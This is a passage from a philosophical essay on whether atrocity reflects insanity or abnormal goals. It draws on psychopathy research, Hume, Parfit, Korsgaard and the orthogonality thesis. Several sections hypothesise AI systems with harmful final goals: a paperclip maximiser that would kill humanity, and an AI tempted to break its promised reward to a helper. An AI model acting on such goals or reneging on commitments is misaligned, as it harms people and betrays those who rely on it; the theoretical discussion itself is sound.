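Whether JoJo fails to understand part of the world depends on what moral judgments are about. Moral realists think some acts are wrong whatever anybody thinks of them, so on their view JoJo is mistaken about torture much as someone might be mistaken about the age of the earth. If there are no moral facts, JoJo cannot be ignorant of them, and he differs from his critics only in what he wants. Contractualists take a middle position, holding that moral truths depend on what reasonable people would agree to.

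Faraci and Shoemaker think that Wolf treats moral facts too much like physical objects that any sane person can see. On a contractualist view, they say, JoJo may have no incapacity and may just have had too little normal human contact to learn what others would agree to. But Russell points out that Wolf's book commits her only to some non-arbitrary standards for judging values, which need not pick out a single correct system. Her verdict on JoJo could hold on that basis, since it is hard to think of a plausible standard that allows torture on a whim, but it could not hold if all such standards were arbitrary.

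Even if there are moral facts, a person might know them and not care. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that torture has a value of *b* to a dictator, that he gives a probability of *m* to its being wrong, and that avoiding wrongdoing has a value of *w* to him. Then

EU(torture) = b − m × w

Let *b* be 20. JoJo cares about doing right, so his *w* is 100, but he is certain that torture is right, so his *m* is 0. Another dictator, Viktor, is certain that torture is wrong, so his *m* is 1, but he does not care at all, so his *w* is 0. Torture is therefore worth 20 to each of them. If a philosopher persuaded JoJo that torture was as likely to be wrong as not, its value to him would fall to 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −30, and he would stop. The same argument would not stop Viktor, because he already believes torture is wrong and does not care.

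JoJo fits the moral-ignorance explanation and Viktor fits the abnormal-goal explanation, although Viktor is abnormal because he lacks a goal that most people have. The two cases closely resemble those of Anna and Boris. JoJo needs a true belief, while Viktor needs a reason to care about it.

Some philosophers deny that Viktor is possible. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive not to do it. They would say that Viktor only means that other people call torture wrong, and that he has not judged it wrong himself. Motivational externalists think that Viktor can make the judgment without having the motive.

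If internalism and realism are both true, complete indifference to wrongdoing always involves a failure to recognise a fact, and Viktor is insane by Wolf's standard. But most internalists accept that the motive to avoid wrongdoing can be weak. If Viktor's *w* were 5, torture would still be worth 15 to him, and he would carry on with a slightly bad conscience. So even if this form of internalism is true, it doesn't follow that people who do terrible things fail to understand that what they do is wrong.

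### Psychopathy and moral judgment

Psychopaths are reputed to be the real people most like Viktor. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, little guilt or empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. It is not psychosis, and the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern concept, listed the absence of delusions among its features. Examiners usually assess offenders with a 20-item checklist scored from 0 to 40. North American researchers generally count 30 or more as psychopathy, while Europeans often use a lower threshold. Questionnaires measure milder forms of the same traits in the general population.

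Early evidence suggested that psychopaths do not understand morality. Even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only if there is a rule against it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested 10 psychopaths and 10 other patients in British secure hospitals, and the psychopaths failed to make this distinction. They treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, which is an odd mistake for people who supposedly have no moral sense. They might have been trying to impress the examiner.

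Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half were acts people had judged wrong even without a rule against them, so that a prisoner could not look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although IQ and some components of the score did. The result is only partial evidence against the moral-ignorance explanation, because the prisoners only had to identify acts that other people regard as wrong. Viktor would pass this test, and so would JoJo if he had learned what foreigners think.

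Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) asked 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people for their own judgments about moral dilemmas. All three groups thought it less permissible to harm someone through direct physical contact than at a distance, even when either act would save more lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched everyone else's. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, fits the abnormal-goal explanation, but the study measured only the participants' judgments, not how much they cared. It was also so small that a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the psychopathic offenders and the healthy people would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Psychopathic offenders may also give the answers they think a normal person would give, especially if they fear that their answers could affect their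 treatment or release.

Tassy and colleagues compared what people judge acceptable with what they say they would do. They gave 102 French students, 91 of them women, ten dilemmas in which harming one person would save many. In one, deadly fumes drift towards 53 hospital patients, and the participant can divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Half answered the question about acceptability first, and the rest answered the one about action first.

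Psychopathy scores did not predict what the students found acceptable (p = 0.945), but they did predict what they said they would do (p = 0.048). The effect came from the part of the questionnaire that measures emotional coldness and manipulation. Students who scored 10 points higher on that part, nearly two standard deviations, had about 50 percent higher odds of saying they would sacrifice the one person. This is consistent with psychopathic traits affecting how much people care about a moral judgment and not which judgment they make. But the evidence is thin. The effect of overall psychopathy scores on choice was only just significant, none of the students was a diagnosed psychopath, and all of them were describing imaginary actions.

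Such answers are also hard to interpret. A student who would divert the fumes might be unusually keen to save lives or unusually untroubled by killing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think the second is much more likely in people with psychopathic traits, and describe a way to separate the two. In one of their dilemmas, a hospital director can stop a virus by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. The virus kills children and old people in one version but only causes stomach cramps in another. In other versions, the student will die unless the director acts, by moving her out of quarantine and risking an outbreak. Someone who cares about total harm will change his answer with the severity of the virus. Someone who cares about the rule against killing will refuse to give the drug however severe the virus is, and someone who dislikes taking action will do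 nothing in any version.

When Gawronski and four colleagues used this method in 2017, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive both to moral norms and to consequences. So when these people seem willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good, it is not because they care more about the greater good. The finding suggests that their choices are better explained by unusually weak concern for other people than by a different moral theory.

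### Judgments about causing fear

Psychopaths may understand some kinds of wrongdoing better than other kinds. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suspected that people with psychopathic traits know that injuring someone is wrong, because everyone learns that rule, but do not see what is bad about frightening people. In their first study, 40 students and other adults rated how acceptable it was to say things like "You better watch your back" to someone. Those with higher psychopathy scores found frightening remarks more acceptable (r = 0.35), but they cared about physical harm roughly as much as everyone else.

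For the next two studies, with 39 and 51 participants, the researchers wrote scenarios in four versions. In one scenario, a stranger in a park laughs at the participant, who throws a rock at him. The rock either knocks him out or just misses him, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. The half of the participants with lower psychopathy scores thought that frightening the man was worse than missing him without his noticing, while the other half saw no significant difference. Both halves agreed that hitting him was worse.

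When the researchers asked how frightened the victim would be, participants' total psychopathy scores made no detectable difference to their answers. Cardinale and Marsh caution that they had made the fear obvious, so the scenarios were poorly suited to finding such a difference. Taken at face value, though, the results suggest that participants with high scores understood the victim's fear but did not count it as a reason against the act. A moral realist could call this ignorance of a moral fact about fear. Someone who rejects moral facts would say that these participants cared less about other people's fear, and the data fit both interpretations.

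The statistics are fairly weak. The contrast depends on splitting the participants into halves by score. When the researchers corrected for high scorers' general tendency to find everything more acceptable and looked for a steady trend across all the scores, they found none. In the third study, the difference between the halves narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). People in that study who were more tolerant of causing fear also reported more aggression in pursuit of some aim (r = 0.44), but not significantly more in response to provocation. This fits the idea that indifference to causing fear makes threats a more attractive means to an end.

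*Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) pooled the available studies and found that psychopathy was weakly correlated with responses to moral dilemmas (0.16) and with less developed moral reasoning (0.10). If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55 percent of people with above-average psychopathy would also give an above-average number of unusual answers to the dilemmas, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Such a small difference could not explain why some psychopaths commit terrible crimes. Moral ignorance may still explain the crimes of particular people, but psychopaths as a group mostly know which acts are wrong, in the sense that these tests can measure.

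### Psychopaths as planners

Cleckley's list of the features of psychopathy includes good intelligence, but also poor judgment, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan. If he was right, real psychopaths are weaker examples of competent planning than the calm, brilliant planners that films tend to show.

In 1957 David Lykken asked people to find their way through a maze by pressing the right lever at each step. Some of the wrong levers also gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the route about as well as the others but did less to avoid the shocks. Lykken attributed this weakness in passive avoidance (learning to avoid punished actions) to a lack of fear. In 1970 Frank Schmauk found that psychopathic prisoners learned well when the penalty was losing money, but poorly when it was a shock or disapproval. These results favour an explanation in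 terms of goals, because a person who learns from the penalties he minds seems able to plan but to have unusual priorities.

The planner may also have a fault. Cardinale and Marsh note that psychopathic people find pain unpleasant when it comes but show weaker bodily signs of fear while they wait for it. If they will mind the pain later, ignoring it now is a mistake by their own standards. This resembles the error Socrates described in the *Protagoras*, in which something distant looks smaller than it is.

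A card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues gave to prisoners in 1987 provides clearer evidence of faulty planning. The chance that a card would win money started at 90 percent and fell by 10 percentage points after every ten cards until it reached zero. If each win or loss is one unit, a player who stops after 50 cards will be 20 units ahead on average, while a player who turns over all 100 will be 10 units behind. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and lost more money. They wanted the money, so unusual goals do not explain the result. But when the researchers made everyone wait five seconds after each card, the difference disappeared.

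Other experiments reverse a rule that participants have already learned. For example, one of two pictures usually wins points at first, and then the other starts to win instead. In 2006 Budhani, Richell and Blair found that psychopathic offenders learned the first rule as well as other people but had more trouble switching. They tended to keep following a rule that had been correct until recently. This could mean that they were slow to change their beliefs, or that they had changed them but could not stop making the old choice.

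Researchers disagree about the cause. Newman thought psychopaths pursuing a reward pay too little attention to anything else, which would explain why the pause helped. Blair attributes the difficulty to parts of the brain that link actions with their expected value. In 2015 Smith and Lilienfeld pooled studies of Newman's theory and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between psychopathy and the predicted difficulties. That correlation is real but modest, so many psychopathic people would do no worse than average on these tasks. Most of the studies tested prisoners, who may be worse at planning than psychopaths whom the police have never caught.

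A person with modest faults of this kind can still plan a murder. Woodworth and Porter examined the files of 125 Canadian men who had committed homicide, and in 2002 reported that 93 percent of the killings by psychopaths were mainly instrumental rather than emotional, compared with 48 percent of those by other offenders. Faulty planning therefore does not explain most of these psychopaths' killings, though it may help to explain why many psychopaths return to crime after punishment. A man who wants to rob and kill a shopkeeper can rely on the shop's regular opening hours, but whether robbery is still worth the risk depends on odds that change, as they did in Newman's card game.

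## Whether a competent agent can have any goal

The argument about insanity concludes that the fault lies in a planner's goals. This can be right only if an agent can see the world accurately, plan well and still want something monstrous. Philosophers have long argued about whether such an agent could exist and whether it would be rational if it did. Psychopaths are imperfect examples, since some of them plan poorly.

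### Aristotle and Hume

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself "cleverness". He thinks it deserves praise if the target is good and is mere villainy if the target is bad. A man who robs a bank and leaves no trace may be clever in this sense, but he lacks practical wisdom, which Aristotle thinks requires a good target as well as cleverness. Only a good person can therefore be practically wise.

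Aristotle therefore accepts that competent people can have bad goals, but he would call those goals mistaken. He says that vice deceives people about the starting points of action, meaning the ends worth pursuing. The clever villain reasons well from a wrong idea of what is best.

David Hume denied that a desire can itself be contrary to reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to the scratching of his finger. He argued that reason deals with truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. The facts can contradict a belief that a bridge is safe, but not a wish to cross it, because the wish, like thirst, doesn't represent anything.

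Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when a person chooses means that will not achieve his end. In both cases, he said, the fault is really in the person's judgment. The first case corresponds to an error in the world model, and the second to an error in the planner. Anna's wish to burn down the transmitter building is unreasonable in this loose sense because it depends on her false belief that the transmitter is deadly. Boris, who wants the building gone for its own sake, is not unreasonable in either way.

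Hume thought that people condemn a preference for letting the world perish because of how they feel about it, and that reasoning alone could not produce the condemnation. He was not defending the preference. His argument depends on the claim that a desire represents nothing. A follower of Aristotle can reply that wanting something is partly seeing it as good, and that this may be wrong.

### The orthogonality thesis

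Bostrom made a related claim about all possible minds, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental competence. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to cover having sensible goals as well as reasoning well. He also allows exceptions to the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

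In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for instance because it would need twenty years to check what its goal was. Neither exception covers a typical atrocity, since killing everyone in a building is a simple aim that does not refer to the killer's intelligence.

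Writers distinguish weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis in two different ways. On Arbital, the weak form is that, for any achievable goal, some possible design yields a competent agent with that goal. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special defect to keep the goal, such as an inability to notice how pointless it is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) defines the weak form as the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, and the strong form as the claim that nearly every pairing is possible in every environment.

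Arbital's distinction matters for human killers. If a man would stop wanting to kill once he thought about what his victims would feel, some of the fault would lie in his world model or his planner, but step 6 of the argument puts all of it in his goals.

### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, and it gives no estimate of how many there are. Bostrom says in a note that it might be hard in practice to give a highly intelligent agent a particular goal. Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could actually build. The name can be misread as the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, because statisticians sometimes use "orthogonal" in that sense.

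In a hypothetical town of 100 skilled planners and 100 poor ones, one of the skilled planners and ten of the poor ones want to burn down buildings for the sake of it. Every combination of skill and goal exists in the town, so being skilled does not rule out wanting to start fires. But skill and goals are far from independent. A resident picked at random has a 5.5 percent chance of wanting to start fires, while a skilled planner picked at random has a 1 percent chance.

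If somebody burns down a well-guarded building, a skilled arsonist is an obvious suspect, even though skilled arsonists are rare. So even if competent people usually have decent goals, abnormal goals may still explain a particular crime. We need evidence about the culprit to judge whether they do.

### Arguments for the thesis

Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If Hume was right, that would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and then want it, because the agent could make the discovery and keep its old goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any belief about what is good, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form such beliefs.

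Another argument comes from the expected-utility formula. A planner takes in utilities as numbers, so an engineer could in principle replace those numbers and leave everything else alone. A satnav can use the same maps and method to find the quickest way to a hospital or, for a gang of robbers, to a bank. Armstrong remarks that the thesis would be trivially true of any AI whose designers gave it a separate utility function. He also points out that people and many kinds of AI have no separate set of utilities that anyone could replace.

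For people, Armstrong relies partly on examples, including saints, serial killers, firefighters and crowds who enjoyed watching torture. Among scientists, he contrasts the humane Charles Darwin with Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. Such examples show that highly intelligent people can behave terribly. They are weaker evidence about final goals, since Ishii may have mainly wanted to win the war or advance his career.

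Armstrong also considers a man with a gun to his head, who may work hard at almost anything the gunman demands. The threat changes what he is trying to do but not his intelligence. He could plan a bombing as well as someone who wanted it for its own sake, so the skill does not come from liking the result.

A similar argument uses an oracle, meaning an AI that accurately answers questions about what each action would lead to. Someone with an oracle could ask which plan would best achieve his goal and then carry it out. He and the oracle together would amount to a highly competent agent with his goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain why the oracle could not exist or why its answers would not help a person with that goal.

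Armstrong argues that people who deny the thesis must believe there is some goal, G, that no efficient agent could have. On their view, a society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to design such an agent would fail, and no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a wealthy human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not pursue it efficiently.

Armstrong's challenge makes it sound absurd to deny that a competent agent can have any goal, but it doesn't refute the denial. If some law connected intelligence with decent goals, all the implausible consequences he describes would follow, just as a society with a million years to spare still could not build a perpetual motion machine. The challenge works better for goals that people have already pursued. Governments have organised genocides with timetables, budgets and supply lines, so competent people can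 aim at mass murder, at least as a means to something else.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a preference could be irrational in itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his own pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. He knows that the pain will be his and that the names of the days are arbitrary, and he has no false beliefs that might explain his indifference.

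Suppose a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and an operation will cause him 100 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday and 2 if he has it on Wednesday. On Monday he counts the Tuesday operation as 0 and the Wednesday one as −2, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday he counts them as −100 and −2, so he tries to cancel. Each day he chooses correctly by that day's preferences. Bostrom therefore takes no position on whether the man is irrational, and says only that he need not be unintelligent.

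Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, summarises her argument and disputes it. Street noted that someone whose preferences change at midnight works against himself. His Monday self plots to make sure that the operation goes ahead, and his Tuesday self tries to escape. He is almost like two agents taking turns with one body, which makes it hard to tell whether the trouble comes from an irrational preference.

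She then described a different man, Indy, who feels pain on Tuesdays but does not mind it. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, rather like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. It seems less irrational for Indy to book the operation for a Tuesday.

The blogger replies that Indy has an ordinary wish to avoid suffering and doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. To test this, the blogger has him choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when he would be brainwashed into thinking it was Wednesday so that his detachment wouldn't help him. If Indy prefers the Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he prefers the Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

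The test shows that Indy is not a clear case of what Parfit had in mind. But the judgment that choosing the Tuesday would be irrational still depends on intuition, and Street doubts such intuitions. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what he values, so someone whose values are fully consistent makes no mistake, however eccentric he is. She applies this even to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer.

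Even if Parfit was right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, it doesn't follow that cruelty is irrational. Ignoring pain on one day of the week seems arbitrary because the day makes no difference to how bad the pain is. Philosophers disagree about whether reason also forbids a killer to care about his own pain and ignore a stranger's. Parfit's example doesn't cast doubt on the existence of such people either. He assumed that the man plans, books operations and acts on his strange preference, because otherwise there would be nothing to criticise.

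### Saucers of mud and radios

G. E. M. Anscombe suggested that some supposed wants may be too strange to make sense. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If a friend asks what he wants it for, and he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and sees nothing good about it, the friend will not understand him. Anscombe argued that a person who wants something must be able to say what seems desirable about it, for example that it would be pleasant or that it is fitting. What he wants need not be morally good.

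Anscombe's condition excludes few atrocities. In one of her own examples, a trapped Nazi who expects to die sets up a mortar to kill some Jewish children nearby. If someone asks why, he can answer that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. She accepted that this answer makes his vile purpose intelligible.

Boris is more like the man who wants mud, because his story includes nothing he likes about destroying the building. Anscombe would want to hear, for example, that he loves the sight of a great fire or that the building reminds him of a humiliation. But plenty of people enjoy fires and resent humiliation. So the more intelligible Boris's goal becomes, the closer his case comes to the ordinary-goal explanation, on which he gives a common motive far too much weight.

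In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn described a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man has no further purpose, such as hearing music or news or avoiding silence. Quinn denied that this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on the radios. On Quinn's view, a desire helps make an action rational only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

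Quinn's man could still be an outstanding planner. He might learn the opening hours of every electrical shop in the city and talk his way past the staff. If Quinn was right, Hume's account of rational action is wrong, because it lets any desire give someone a reason to act. The orthogonality thesis is unaffected, because it only requires that the man could exist and be good at what he does.

### Davidson's principle of charity

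Donald Davidson thought there were limits to how strange an agent could be. Suppose an interpreter meets a stranger whose language he does not speak. He has to work out what the stranger believes, wants and means all at once, and almost any behaviour would fit some combination of odd beliefs and odd desires. The interpreter can make progress only if he assumes that the stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly wants sensible things. Davidson called this the principle of charity. In "Mental Events" (1970) he wrote that an interpreter tries to find the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

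Davidson held that if no charitable interpretation fits a creature's behaviour, the creature has no beliefs or desires. If he is right, an agent that shared no goals with human beings might not have goals at all.

The principle applies to a person's attitudes as a whole, so it allows a few monstrous ones. Someone who plans a massacre also wants to eat, keep warm, arrive on time and stay out of prison until he has finished. Because an observer can understand these wants, he can also identify the horrifying one. Davidson's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a killer to have many ordinary goals alongside the abhorrent one, and does not suggest that the abhorrent goal is impossible.

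An AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would be a harder case for him. Armstrong uses a much less demanding test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. On this test, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has the goal of making ice cream. An observer could therefore recognise an alien goal without finding it sensible.

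### Korsgaard's argument from agency to morality

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to moral norms.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, soldier or friend.
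3. Most of these identities are accidental, and a person could give up any of them.
4. But everyone needs some identity of this kind, because human beings reflect on what they do.
5. So a person who gets reasons from any identity must value his own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private, so he must value the humanity of other people too.

If this is right, a man who murders people for the glory of his movement contradicts himself. His loyalty to the movement gives him reasons only because he values his own humanity, yet he destroys the same humanity in his victims.

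G. A. Cohen replied in the same book with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he feels tempted not to do some hideous thing that the code demands, he reflects on who he is and steels himself to do it. The first three steps seem to apply to him as well as they do to a decent person. Korsgaard granted that his obligations are real in a sense, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he had to give up the role.

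Step 6 is probably the weakest. Korsgaard compared reasons with the meanings of words, which speakers have to share. But the Mafioso can fully understand that his victim has a reason to run away without treating it as a reason to let him go. Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive morality from agency has a similar gap. He argued that agents must claim rights to freedom and well-being, since they need both to act, and that, to be consistent, they must then grant those rights to others. But the Mafioso might fight for his freedom without ever claiming a right to it.

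David Enoch made a more general objection in 2006. Even if being an agent involves moral commitments, someone might ask why they should care about being an agent. They could settle for being a "shmagent", who does most of what agents do but lacks those commitments.

If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would show that the Mafioso is not fully rational, but not that he sees the world inaccurately or plans badly. Korsgaard has to allow for people who stop reflecting too soon, because otherwise nobody could do wrong.

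### Whether intelligence would change an agent's goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would revise a terrible goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Researchers who warn that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity say that such an AI would surpass people in almost every intellectual task and that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon reply that the first claim concerns general intelligence, while the second holds only for the narrower ability to achieve given goals. They count ethical reasoning as an intellectual task, so they argue that an AI that was better at it than people are would realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips.

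They argue that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say where the AI's reflection fails. The AI might be unable to reflect on its goals, never reflect on them despite being able to, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first option because a superintelligent AI could by definition do whatever people can. He rules out the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

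He thinks that such an AI might sometimes reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it, because it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would consider whether switching to the protection of ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, and would nearly always conclude that it wouldn't.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing AI could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not realise that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that an intelligent agent avoids false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false as long as the number of wins stays the same. If the phrase refers to suffering, the AI can work out that the claim is true and still care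 only about Go.

Häggström acknowledges that this reply fails if there is an objective standard that moves everyone who understands it. Intelligence would guarantee moral conduct only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that knew it would act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If each part had a probability of one half, given the parts before it, the probability of all three would be one eighth. Häggström doubts the combination but does not rule it out, and he admits that his argument about stable goals is partly circular because it assumes that the combination is false.

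There are also positions in between. Perhaps unlimited reflection would rule out some goals but leave more than one, and a few of those left might still be monstrous.

People are less rigid than Häggström's paperclip maximiser. They often don't know their final goals, and they change them after arguments, friendships and disappointments. Häggström regards this as a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence. Whether or not he is right, a human killer might give up his aim if he thought about it for longer, but until then he can plan as well as ever. Breivik wrote about his cause at great length for years and still carried out the attacks.

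An agent might also change its goals for reasons unconnected with ethics. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that promises a woman named Alice a reward for her help. Suppose her help adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has helped, the AI does better by withholding the reward, since 10 is more than 7. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI could visibly alter its utility function so that breaking its word subtracted 5, cheating would leave it with only 5. It would then give the reward, so Alice would help and the AI would end up with 7.

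Miller and colleagues think pressures like this could push AIs with very different goals towards nearly the same ones if there were many evenly matched rivals. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. The argument does not apply well to people, who cannot rewrite their values at will or show them openly for others to inspect. A man with murderous aims can usually get other people's cooperation more easily by hiding those aims.

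### Heylighen on evolved intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values, arguing that the two evolved together in living things. An animal's senses already pick out food and danger, rather than giving it a neutral picture of its surroundings from which it then decides what matters. A berry's bitter taste, for example, is both a bad experience and a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill.

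Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs filters like these. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. If a game lasts about 60 turns, as Heylighen assumes, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to work out how every possible action would affect one overriding goal would never act. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem.

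This is a good objection to an agent that checks every option, but an agent with a strange goal can take shortcuts like any other. Chess programs beat grandmasters by scoring positions and exploring only the promising ones. Heylighen could say that such scores are a kind of value, but they can serve different final goals. For example, programmers have written strong programs for a variant of chess in which a player wins by losing all his pieces.

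Human killers already have the filters that Heylighen describes. A man planning an attack notices exits, faces and signs of suspicion with senses that evolved to keep his ancestors alive. Heylighen also stresses that people have many competing values, which tend to restrain one another. A person with a single obsessive aim is therefore improbable, but a killer may have many values and still act on the worst of them.

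Heylighen argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models either, because they absorb human values along with facts from their training texts. This argument is about which values such models are likely to acquire, so it doesn't rule out an intelligent agent with other values. The training texts also contain some very bad human values.

### Rare, immoral and irrational goals

A person who calls a goal abnormal may mean that it is rare, immoral or irrational. The table shows how these judgments can differ for several final goals.

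| Final goal | Rare | Immoral | Irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning every kind of barbed wire | Yes | No | No, if the collector sees something good in it |
| Making a rival suffer | No | Usually | Disputed |
| Avoiding one's own pain, except on future Tuesdays | Yes | No | Yes for Parfit, no for Street |
| Turning on radios, with no further purpose | Yes | No | Quinn says it gives no reason to act |
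| Making as many people as possible suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes for Korsgaard, no for Hume |

The abnormal-goal explanation does not require the agent's final goal to be rational. It could therefore be true of Caligula's torture even if Korsgaard is right that he contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone. Her argument would defeat the bolder claim that nothing is wrong with Caligula's reasoning.

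To rule out the abnormal-goal explanation in every case, a philosophical argument would have to show that nobody who understands the facts well and plans effectively can have an abhorrent final goal. The Moral Realism Tall Order comes close, but it applies only to agents intelligent enough to discover the true morality, and a man can plan a bombing with much less intelligence than that.

Caligula could still be called insane on the grounds that an irrational goal is itself a defect of mind. That is a reasonable use of the word, and Wolf, who counts blindness to values as a kind of insanity, would go further. But premise 1 makes a different charge, that he has a defective grasp of reality. A person can have an irrational goal without that defect, as Parfit's man does when he books his operation for Tuesday knowing exactly how much it will hurt.

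## Whether the goals of people who do great harm are abnormal

A competent person could have an abhorrent final goal, but such goals aren't necessarily the usual reason people do great harm. Step 6 of the argument puts the fault in the goals, and a killer can fit that description while wanting something as common as promotion, revenge or the respect of his friends. One way to tell whether the harm is itself the goal is to ask whether he would have given up the killing if he could have got what he wanted without it. A man who poisons his uncle for an inheritance would presumably have accepted the money as a gift. Boris has no such alternative, because his goal is to destroy the building.

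### The Nuremberg defendants

In November 1945 the Allies put the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany on trial at Nuremberg. Two Americans, the army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert, examined them in prison. Gilbert gave an intelligence test to the 21 men who stood trial in person. Julius Streicher, who had published a violently anti-Semitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court later acquitted, had the highest, 143. The average was 128, which is higher than the scores of about 97 percent of people.

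Kelley and Gilbert also used the Rorschach test, in which a person says what he sees in ten inkblots. Many psychologists then believed that the answers revealed disordered thinking and hidden traits. The two men, who were writing rival books, drew nearly opposite conclusions. Kelley wrote in *22 Cells in Nuremberg* (1947) that the defendants were ambitious and domineering but not insane, and that similar people lived in every country. Gilbert thought that several had severe personality defects, and he described Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, as an aggressive psychopath. Since they had examined the same men, their conclusions must have depended heavily on the examiner.

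Psychologists argued about the inkblot records for another fifty years. In 1975 Florence Miale and Michael Selzer published an analysis that found nearly all the defendants disturbed, but they knew whose answers they were reading. A year later Molly Harrower removed the names, mixed some of the records with those of clergymen and psychiatric patients, and asked experts to sort them, but the experts could not pick out the Nazis. In 1978 Barry Ritzler scored the records numerically and concluded that the defendants seemed low in empathy but not grossly disturbed. When Harrower, Ritzler and two colleagues rescored the records by a standardised method in 1995, they found the men too varied to share a personality type.

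Hiding the defendants' names removes the scorer's prejudice, but the Rorschach is still not a good test of what someone wants. At best it is fairly good at detecting disordered thinking, so these results mainly suggest that the defendants were not psychotic.

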